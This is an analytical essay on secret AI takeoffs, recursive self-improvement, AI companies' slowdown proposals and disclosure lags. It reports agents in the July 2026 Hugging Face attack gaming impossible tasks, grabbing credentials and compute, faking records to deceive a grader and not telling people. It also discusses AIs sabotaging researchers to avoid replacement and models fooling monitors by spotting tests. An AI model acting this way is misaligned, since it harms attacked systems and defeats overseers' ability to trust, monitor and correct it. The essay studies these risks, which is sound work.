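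Suppliers such as chipmakers and electricity companies help in a similar way. They profit from any growth in AI, whether people or machines do the research. Nvidia goes further by investing in companies such as Noeri, but it would still do well if nobody ever automated AI research.

Rivals help speed up a takeoff by publishing their research. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Safety researchers have also helped this way. That same year, Christiano and his colleagues published a method for training AI on human judgements, partly to make AI do what people want. Five years later, OpenAI used a version of it to make ChatGPT pleasant to talk to, and ChatGPT's success brought a lot of money into the industry.

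These helpers differ in what they can give a secret project and how likely they are to expose it.

| Helper | What it can give | Could the project stay hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| A large laboratory's own leaders | Chips, money and experienced staff | Yes, unless insiders talk |
| Private investors | Usually up to about $1 billion at a time | The company is known, but its method can stay secret |
| Stock-market investors | Tens of billions of dollars | Less easily, because the company must describe its main risks |
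| Academic researchers | Ideas and trained students | Yes, because nobody can see which company uses a published idea |
| Governments | Money, permits, legal protection and official secrecy | From the public, often; from foreign spies, perhaps not |
| People who welcome machine successors | Persuasion, or skilled work as employees | Yes, if they work quietly |
| Chip and power suppliers | Computing and electricity | Yes, because they see the amount and not the use |
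| Customers | Fees and examples of real work | Yes, because most never ask |
| Rivals | Published methods | Yes, because they don't know they are helping |

A large laboratory needs almost no new help from others to speed up a takeoff, because it already has the chips and its customers pay for much of its research without knowing what that research is. A start-up first has to describe its plans to investors. Discovery Loop, for example, publicly described its improvement loops when it announced its funding, and it has begun sharing early results with a small group of companies.

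Governments could do the most to keep a breakthrough secret and speed up a takeoff. An official programme could classify the work, so that an employee who talked to a journalist might go to prison rather than just lose their job. It could also give a start-up the computing power it lacks. But many officials would then know about the project, and some might want to slow it down or move it under military control.

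Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That amount is within the 2025 forum post's main estimate for the cost of an intelligence explosion. But to raise the money, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus, in which it disclosed that it had delayed training its next model.

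### The calls to slow down

Employees of frontier AI companies are among the people best placed to speed up a takeoff, but some have asked for help slowing it down. Their July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to help pace AI research. The employees didn't promise to stop working on automated research themselves.

Amodei borrowed the phrase for his September essay. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He argued that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement very carefully, "if at all". The attack on Hugging Face had also changed his mind. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over computers across the internet.

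He had opposed the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 because he thought researchers could have learned little from the models of that time, which were too weak to deceive anyone or act for long on their own. He now considers today's models a "gold mine" for studying what goes wrong. Besides outside evaluators, he called in his essay for agreement among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments. He noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, so governments may have to offer legal protection for slowing down as well as for speeding up.

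OpenAI paused later that month, at what it called a "real competitive cost". In November, METR's finding about Anthropic showed how little these calls had slowed the industry so far. On 30 November, both companies made new proposals.

Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). UA.News adds that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees following, and that smaller research projects have continued. Amodei also says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

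The delay is small compared with the acceleration. If Anthropic works at twice its old pace, it normally makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Even if all its research had stopped for six weeks, it would still have made almost 1.8 years' worth of progress at the old pace that year.

He also proposed a legal speed limit on AI development, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

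This is the only proposal aimed directly at automated research, and it would matter most in a fast takeoff. Suppose a company's AI builds six models in a row, taking 120 days to build the first and half as long for each model as for the one before. It would finish in about eight months. Waits of 90 days between models would stretch this to almost two years, while waits of 14 days would add only ten weeks. The real delays would be shorter, since older models could keep working during each wait. A company could also describe some of its capability research as safety work. The two are hard to separate. With Clune's methods, for example, a system that finds and repairs a model's failures may also make the model more capable.

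OpenAI's plan would limit how far AI gets ahead of people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the plan leaves out where the first limit would be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay below the limit while its models became much better at research.

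The blog Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic's delay means much. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the training start. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying the run by more than a month to protect the model from theft, and its products kept coming out on time. The blog accepts that something in the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Its objection about verification would be much weaker if embedded evaluators could check the dates and publish their findings.

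There is also a commercial reason for suspicion, since a rule that slowed everyone equally would help the leading company stay ahead. But Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, which gives smaller ones a chance to catch up. Recursive, Mirendil and Discovery Loop might not have to wait at all between one self-improving model and the next, at least until one of them advanced enough to count as a frontier company.

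## Whether AI systems would help, and whether their owners would notice

A legal waiting period between models might not restrain an AI system that wanted to improve itself and could do so without permission, even if the company that owned it obeyed the law. Writers on AI risk have long expected capable systems to want this, whatever their owners asked them to do.

The standard argument begins with an AI that has almost any goal, such as making paper clips. It would make more paper clips if it were more capable, so it has a reason to improve itself even though nobody told it to. The improved version has the same reason and is better able to act on it. The AI also has a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help with nearly any goal. The argument further assumes that a system's goals are independent of its abilities, so a brilliant AI could pursue something worthless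 or harmful.

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts these premises but draws the opposite conclusion in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that a more capable AI would threaten the AI that made it for the same reasons it would threaten people. He uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, whether or not it has feelings.

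### Why a successor could be a rival

If the paper-clip AI builds a stronger AI and tells it to collect steel, the steel AI might start taking apart the computers its maker runs on. The obvious remedy is to give the successor its maker's goal, and Salib considers two ways to do this.

If an AI copies the goal "make as many paper clips as I can" into its successor, the successor will count only its own paper clips. The two systems then compete for metal, and the stronger one wins. Salib expects most AI goals to refer to the system itself in this way, because rewarding a system for every paper clip that anyone makes would teach it very little during training.

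Alternatively, the AI could train its successor on a single shared count of paper clips, so that neither gains by beating the other. But a system can learn to want something other than what its training rewarded. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, but people came to want food and sex. In an experiment that Salib describes, researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world with more chests than keys. When they then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had learned to value keys at least as much as open chests.

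An AI trained to make paper clips might care about bending metal instead. If its successor discovers that casting is faster, the successor may come to care about casting. It will make more paper clips, but it will have failed by the first AI's standards. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its own goals among billions of numbers and check that the successor had the same ones. Human researchers face the same problem with the models they build.

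### Three abilities and a plateau

An AI would hold back for this reason only if it recognised the risk. Salib therefore asks in what order AI will gain three abilities: improving AI, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor (making sure the successor shares its maker's goals).

| Order of abilities | What the AI would do |
|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improve itself for a while, then stop until it can align a successor |
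| Improve, align, recognise | Improve itself without stopping |
| Recognise first, then the other two in either order | Wait until it can both improve and align |
| Align first, then the other two in either order | Improve itself without stopping, as soon as it can |

He thinks AI will most likely learn to recognise the risk first, then to improve AI, and only then to align a successor, because each is harder than the last. Ordinary filmgoers understand that a powerful AI might turn on its makers. Few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. There are also many more ways to build a capable AI than a capable and aligned one, so a researcher will probably find an unaligned design first.

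Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at about human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". That would give people a chance to solve alignment before AI does. He would still be optimistic if alignment turned out to be easier than he thinks, because people should then solve it soon. But an AI that solved alignment first would align its successors to its own goals, which might be very different from ours.

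He also argues that AI systems could stop one another from racing ahead. They might coordinate by revealing their code to each other or, if they are copies, by predicting each other's choices, and there would be only a few of them at first. They might also sabotage human researchers by corrupting data or adding bugs. Their motives would include the danger from a stronger AI and a selfish one, which is that people tend to switch off old models once they have better ones.

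### Where the reply is weak

Salib's argument is strongest when an AI retrains itself or builds a new system, and weaker for improvements that leave its goals alone, such as faster chips or more copies. He replies that an AI might need to build a chip factory, which people would notice, and that a mind running at enormous speed might come to want different things. He adds that large groups of copies can drift away from their members' goals, as companies and governments do. These are reasons for caution, but an AI could take small steps. It could rent existing chips, run a thousand copies of itself for a week and then delete them. It could also build better tools without changing how it thinks.

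Waiting can be risky too. Suppose an AI expects its owners to replace it within a year, with a 10% chance that anything will pursue its goals afterwards. If a successor it built in secret would have a 30% chance of sharing those goals, building one gives them a better chance, even though the successor would probably be a rival. The threat of replacement could therefore push an AI towards self-improvement as well as sabotage.

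An AI with a simple goal might also find it easier to check that a successor shared that goal. If so, Salib's argument would apply more strongly to a system with complicated, humanlike values than to one whose only goal was to make paper clips.

The most important exception today is an AI that does research because someone told it to. Salib is answering a claim about what AI systems would choose for themselves, and he warns that people could still push AI past human level. He found that GPT-4 could explain the risk that one AI poses to another. Today's models can do much more AI research than GPT-4 could, so the first two abilities seem to be arriving in the order he expected. But the pause hasn't followed, because developers train their models to follow instructions and then tell them to do research.

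### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports rapid progress on CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Anthropic acknowledges that public tests like this can't show how much AI speeds up the company's own research.

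Anthropic also says that Claude writes over 80% of the code it adds to its products and systems, but this doesn't mean Claude does 80% of the research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that waiting for people to review that code now slows the company down. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

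In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". Anthropic counts Claude as leading work at a level it calls AL4, where people still supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure would be too high if the models overrated Claude's part in it.

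In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in. OpenAI's claim also rests on its own measurements.

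Neither measure gives the speed of research directly. Suppose people complete 74 projects, as they did before, and Claude leads 26 extra ones. Claude's share is 26%, but the company has completed 35% more projects. The gain in useful research is smaller than that if nobody had thought the extra projects worth doing, and could be much larger if they are the most important ones.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR, an outside organization, later found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding compares two dates, so it may include the effects of more staff and chips.

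### Hanson's confidence in testing

An owner who asks a model to speed up research will probably notice if it succeeds. The owner would find it harder to notice if the model were also doing something else or hiding some of its abilities. Hanson doubts that owners who closely monitor profitable AI systems would miss a radical change in them. *While I've written on this many times before* quotes his 2023 remark that the chatbots of the time were especially unlike the systems people feared, which would improve themselves, act on their own and hide their intentions.

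Critics commenting on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replied that developers often didn't know what their models could do, even for a while after training. One wrote that companies had no good measure of dangerous abilities and nothing that would automatically stop a training run if a model became too capable. The same critic cited Bing's chat feature, which had insulted and threatened some of its first users, as an example of poor testing before release. Another commenter pointed out that Log4Shell, a serious flaw in software used across the internet, went unnoticed for about seven years.

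One reply defended Hanson's view on the grounds that businesses track their revenue closely and would investigate if customers started leaving. That argument holds for a product that annoys people, but as the critic answered, a system planning to seize power would have no reason to lose its owner money beforehand.

Developers and outside evaluators test for dangerous abilities much more than they did in 2023, but some of their tests have become too easy. METR found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, which was close to the limit of what METR could measure. An owner with such a result knows the model is very capable but can't tell how much more it can do.

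Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human judges. That model is now more than a year old. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but an owner who relies on tests has to consider that it might.

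### What the agents did in July 2026

Hanson's chatbots were unlike the systems people feared, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were more like them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 records of these agents' actions, along with the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

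OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, intending each to work alone. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat and found one another. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. Roughly 700 went on to join the attack.

The agents divided up the work, put particular agents in charge of particular jobs and let others veto risky plans. One agent took over another's unfinished project and directed hundreds of other agents. Some of this coordination failed. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a plan, got no reply and went ahead.

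The investigators had an AI system classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about or reach the program that would grade them | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To get shared computer systems or login details | 66 |
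| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

This is some evidence for the standard argument. The agents' task was to pass a hacking test, but about two thirds of this group also sought resources that could help with many tasks. They gained access, tools and collaborators, but didn't try to build smarter successors. These gains didn't change their goals, so under Salib's argument an AI has little reason to avoid such improvements.

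The agents' behaviour also counts against his expectation that copies would become rivals. About 95% of the agents involved came from a single model, and many shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail so that others could learn from the result, though several of them believed they had already failed and so had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which could explain the behaviour without any deeper loyalty.

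Salib is right that AI systems can coordinate, but these agents didn't use that ability to restrain each other. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data, but more often they carried on. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

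### What their owner noticed

OpenAI had an early warning. On 4 July, heavy traffic from its agents caused an internal system to fail, and the company started a security investigation the next day. Its repairs dealt with part of the cause and erased an earlier message board. But OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the following evening agents had set up two new boards. The company connected its models to the attack on Hugging Face only about a week after the attack ended.

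None of the agents told a person. The investigators found only between three and six that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, while others saw no easy way to do it. An owner could at least test whether the lack of an easy way was the real obstacle by providing a simple reporting channel.

The evidence of deliberate concealment is mixed. The agents seldom wrote about deceiving people, but they worked hard to deceive the automated grader, which they wrongly believed would read the record of their actions. Agents created false entries in at least 96 of the records, or about 7%. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler false entries. An owner who relies on an automated grader could be misled even if no agent set out to deceive a human. OpenAI's grader didn't check how an agent had found its answer, so an agent that cheated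 could have earned full marks.

The written reasoning gives Hanson's view some support, because agents often stated their intentions openly in it. Someone reading it during the attack would have understood a lot. But many records run to millions of words or word fragments. If each contained 3 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 200 hours to read one record and about 130 working years to read all 1,300.

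The investigators had six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of that model. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They saw no sign that it had lied, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. The published report doesn't establish how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

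The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI developers and wants companies to record such cases systematically and investigate what motivated the models. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the Hugging Face investigators called the attack a "major warning shot" and suggested that it might be the last.

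Owners will probably need AI systems to monitor other AI systems, since people can't read all the records of what those systems do. Owners could test a monitor by planting known misbehaviour in some of the records and counting how many cases it reports. This would catch a careless monitor, but one that recognised the planted cases as tests could report all of them and still not report real misbehaviour.

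## How secrecy changes the speed of takeoff

A company can know exactly what its models are doing and keep that knowledge to itself, so a takeoff can look more sudden from outside than from inside. Secrecy may also slow the takeoff itself, because a secret project gets less outside help.

### How far outsiders fall behind

Suppose the capability of a company's best model doubles every d months, and outsiders learn about each advance g months late. The best model they know about is then behind the company's real best by a factor of

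2^(g/d)

Suppose outsiders learn about a company's progress only after a delay. Each time capability doubles during that delay, the ratio between the company's best model and what outsiders think it has also doubles. Capability here has to mean something that can double, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish without help. With a six-month delay and a four-month doubling time, the company's best model is about 2.8 times as capable as outsiders think. If capability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable as they think.

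| Doubling time inside the company | Gap after a 1-month lag | Gap after a 3-month lag | Gap after a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |

Halving the lag reduces the gap to its square root, so faster reporting helps most when progress is fast. If the doubling time fell from four months to one, the lag would have to fall from six months to six weeks to keep the gap at 2.8. The quarterly summaries in the new state laws would be too infrequent for that.

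By the same arithmetic, smooth progress can look like a jump. Imagine a company that releases its best model every six months. Its models double in capability every four months during the first year, every two months for the next half-year, and every month for the half-year after that. The four releases are 2.8, 2.8, 8 and 64 times as capable as the ones before them. People inside the company never see capability more than double in a month, but customers see a 64-fold jump after three much smaller ones.

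*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* predicts roughly this pattern. A commenter replied that slow, predictable acceleration wouldn't feel very sudden, and that better AI isn't always more useful, because extra intelligence often brings diminishing returns. A model that can work alone for 64 times as long may be worth little more to a law firm whose longest job takes a week.

The leap also looks modest on AI Impacts' scale, which measures a jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. A 64-fold gain is six doublings, which would have taken two years at one doubling every four months. Six months have passed since the last release, so the discontinuity is only a year and a half.

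Suppose an AI company releases a model every six months, and its models have been doubling in capability every four months. Then a new training method makes them 16 times as capable overnight. The next release is 16 × 2.8, or about 45, times as capable as the last one. Smooth progress with a doubling every 33 days would produce the same result, so outsiders who see only the two releases can't tell which happened. They would have to wait another six months for the following release, which would be 2.8 times as capable again if the jump was a one-off, or 45 times if progress was smooth. With dated test scores from inside the company, they could tell immediately.

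### What a secret project loses and keeps

Bostrom's equation divides optimization power by recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement. The power comes from three sources:

rate of improvement = (project's effort + outside world's effort + AI's own effort) / recalcitrance

Secrecy mainly removes part of the outside world's effort. A company that hides its best model loses the revenue and user feedback the model would have brought, and the partners who would have built on it. But it still has access to everything other people publish, and it protects its lead.

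Suppose the project supplies 40 units of effort, the outside world 40 and the AI 20. If 15 of the outside world's units come from published ideas, a project that goes secret keeps those but loses the other 25, and slows by a quarter. Later the AI supplies 300 units and the other figures are unchanged. The project still loses 25 units by being secret, but the total is now 380, so it slows by only about 7%. A company would therefore lose least by hiding after its AI has begun to do most of the work, which is also when outsiders would most want to know.

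The three terms aren't really separate, because the AI's own effort depends on chips, which cost money. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which better models earn an AI company more revenue, which buys the chips and data that make the next models better. They say this is "self-evidently already occurring". A secret project weakens the loop by giving up revenue, but they expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the one in which AI improves research directly. The lost revenue might therefore matter a great deal in a three-year takeoff but hardly at all in a six-month one. They also note that AI companies fund most of their spending with investors' money, so a secret project could keep much of the loop going if its investors stayed confident.

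The effect of losing user feedback depends on where useful data comes from. The economists cite an argument that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If models need examples of people's real work, a secret project will run short of them. But AI systems may learn to design their own training exercises, which would make data from users less important.

Secrecy can also increase the project's own effort, by freeing the staff and chips that a public release would have needed.

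### When laboratories stop learning from each other

One company's secrecy affects other companies too. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models when improvements in AI research start to feed on themselves. He uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

reproduction number = (gain in future research × share of the gain that survives development) / rate at which research gets harder

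Suppose a small improvement could make future research 6% more productive, but half of that gain is lost in testing and integration. Research also becomes 4% less productive because the easiest discoveries are gone. Dividing the remaining 3% gain by the 4% loss gives a reproduction number of 0.75. Because this is below 1, the improvement's effects fade from one generation of models to the next, whereas they would grow if the number were above 1.

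Laboratories that share their improvements can raise the whole field's reproduction number above 1, even if none of them could reach that alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7. If each also passes on improvements worth 0.4 to the other, the pair's number is 0.7 + 0.4, or 1.1. If they stop sharing, it falls back to 0.7.

If only one of them goes secret and keeps reading the other's papers, the pair's number still falls to 0.7, because the secret laboratory's discoveries no longer come back to it with the other's improvements. A laboratory that went secret would lose less in a larger field. With four laboratories that each pass on improvements worth 0.2 to each of the others, the field's number is 1.3. When one goes secret, the number for the other three is still 1.1, and the secret one benefits from growth it no longer contributes to.

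Burtsev simulates three such networks and measures how long each takes to reach AGI and then superintelligence.

| Network | Research effort, compared with a baseline | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories that share little | 1.0 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open laboratories that share a lot | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Rival blocs of countries | 1.2 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

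The open laboratories go from AGI to superintelligence in less than half the time the closed ones need, with less effort. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured how much real laboratories learn from each other, so the years aren't forecasts. But his model gives a reason to think that secrecy about methods could slow the whole field. Secrecy about a capability would matter much less, because rivals learn little from a test score about how to build the AI that earned it. Withholding the AI itself would have an effect somewhere in between, since rivals' researchers could have used it in their own work.

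The length of the development cycle also limits the speed of a takeoff. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and improvements take six months to reach the next model, an extra gain can grow by at most half every six months, however many chips the company buys. A takeoff lasting days would need a far shorter cycle. A company could shorten its cycle by never preparing its models for the public. Burtsev gives his closed laboratories a delay of 0.3 years, compared with 0.5 for the open ones. Keeping its models private might therefore speed a company up, even if keeping its methods secret slows everyone else down.

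Even the company may not notice when its reproduction number passes 1, because gains grow so slowly at first that they look like ordinary progress. A reporting rule can't shorten that part of the delay, since nobody yet has anything to report.

### Will rivals catch up before the news gets out?

Suppose a company reaches a new capability on 1 January, and its nearest rival would get there without help on 1 May. If the company announces the capability on 1 March, the public knows for two months that one company is ahead. If it plans to wait until 1 July, the rival will already have had the capability for two months and may announce it first. The capability stays secret only while every company that has it keeps quiet, so a company is less likely to keep it secret for long when a rival is close behind.

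The few AI capabilities with known dates stayed hidden for about one to seven months. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, is a starting point for estimating how quickly rivals catch up. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. On those figures, rivals could often match a hidden capability before the public heard of it.

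But the estimate is an imperfect guide to the gap between leading laboratories. It compares open models with the closed models that companies have released, and leaves out any better models they have kept internal. If a company's internal models were three months ahead of its public ones, open models that trailed the public ones by four months would trail the internal ones by about seven. Developers of open models can also study and distil public models, which they couldn't do with a secret one.

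Other leading laboratories might catch up faster than open-weight developers, because they usually have more chips and researchers. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models within two weeks of each other, which Epoch scored at 155.3, 155.9 and 156.6. The differences are far smaller than Epoch's margins of error, so these public models were about equally capable, though the companies' private models may have differed much more.

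The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of whether models can understand photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. On the main index, a gap in points can't be converted exactly into months. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Rivals may also need to hear about a capability before they start trying to match it. If they hear about it after six months and take another four to copy it, the front-runner's lead is ten months. In that case, secrecy lengthens both the lead and the time before the public finds out.

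### Could a slow takeoff still have one winner?

A project has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is large enough for it to take control of the world. Such an advantage is easiest to imagine in a takeoff that lasts days, when rivals have no time to respond. Kokotajlo has argued that a slow takeoff could also produce one.

The argument uses the same formula, with the lead in place of the disclosure lag. Suppose a rival is six months behind. When capability doubles every four months, the front-runner is 2.8 times as capable. Two years later, when both companies' capability doubles every month, the front-runner is 64 times as capable, although the rival is still six months behind. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that fairly small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to large differences in power.

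A front-runner may lengthen its lead by reading its rivals' papers while keeping its own work secret. Rivals that don't know how far behind they are also have less reason to pool their resources or ask a government to step in.

The main objection is that leads may shrink as progress speeds up. Copying is often much cheaper than inventing, and a commenter on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* had heard that some Chinese developers prefer to stay one or two steps behind for this reason. If capability came to double every month instead of every four months, but the lead fell from six months to six weeks, the front-runner would still be only 2.8 times as capable as its nearest rival.

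The front-runner might also slow down first. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as a laboratory nears the limit of its current approach. Followers still have easier discoveries ahead, so they can close the gap unless the front-runner finds a new approach that raises the limit.

A large lead in capability doesn't automatically bring power. A company with a much better model than its rivals has few factories and no army, so it would need time to turn research into money or weapons. In a slow takeoff, rivals can use their own slightly older models to defend themselves, and voters have time to object. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

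The argument works best if the front-runner can protect its method for the whole takeoff. A company might manage that for six months. Over three years, some of its researchers would probably leave for rivals, and spies would have far longer to steal the method. A government could do better, since it can classify research and restrict others' access to chips, but then the government would gain the advantage instead of the company.

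### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

These scenarios matter most if AI can keep accelerating its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

return on research effort × extra research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research resources have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last term at 6.5, because making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to Epoch's index. The condition therefore holds if each extra point increases research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

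The economists roughly estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported being four times as productive with Mythos Preview, and sixteen increases of 9% would multiply productivity by about four. The economists think the staff's figure is too high, so the true increase per point was probably below 9%. But this is an average over more than a year, and they think the most recent points have raised productivity more than the earlier ones.

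The loop could also run fast for a while and then stall. If a program already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double its speed. Or AI might become much better at improving algorithms without becoming better at most other work. Customers would see little of that kind of acceleration even if the company released every model. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the economists wrote that they didn't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

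Public models showed little sign of a sudden breakthrough up to the spring of 2026. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's best models rose from 126 points in March 2023 to 147 in April 2025, or about 10 points a year. They gained another 12 points in the year to April 2026.

By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI progress inside Anthropic was about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the investigation and looked at test scores for three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8.

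Without METR's access to the unreleased models' scores, outsiders would have had to rely almost entirely on Anthropic's own account of the acceleration. At twice the old pace, an internal model six months ahead of the public ones is ahead by what used to be a year of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

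METR found that faster growth in computing for training didn't explain the speed-up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports its best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI helping with research. On the central estimate, Anthropic was working at 1.9 times its old pace, and would have been working at about 1.2 times that pace without AI's help, so the help made progress about 1.6 times as fast. Rodriguez gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for the overall speed-up and notes that the estimate covers tasks that are easy to measure.

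People disagree about whether this meets Anthropic's own warning threshold. The company's policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August Anthropic said it didn't believe it had met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already met the threshold. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks Anthropic already has.

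Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) adds that Anthropic commissioned the report, that METR has close ties to the industry, and that the findings appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The share sale gave Anthropic a reason to exaggerate how fast it was progressing, but it also had a reason to understate it, because it has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time it reaches the line.

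A doubling of speed doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. In Burtsev's model, progress can be rapid even with a reproduction number below 1, for example when a company spends more. Cunningham and colleagues say what matters is how much each new point on the index adds to research. One relevant finding from METR is that Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

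If each point adds 15%, research effort doubles after five points. So the loop would have passed the economists' threshold if the new model scored less than five points above Mythos 5 and research effort did double. The doubling is doubtful, because the figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and because research also needs experiments that nobody can speed up by working faster. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training models.

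OpenAI's measurements show similar unevenness. An autumn update to *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers still have to do the parts that agents can't, those parts will increasingly limit how fast research can go.

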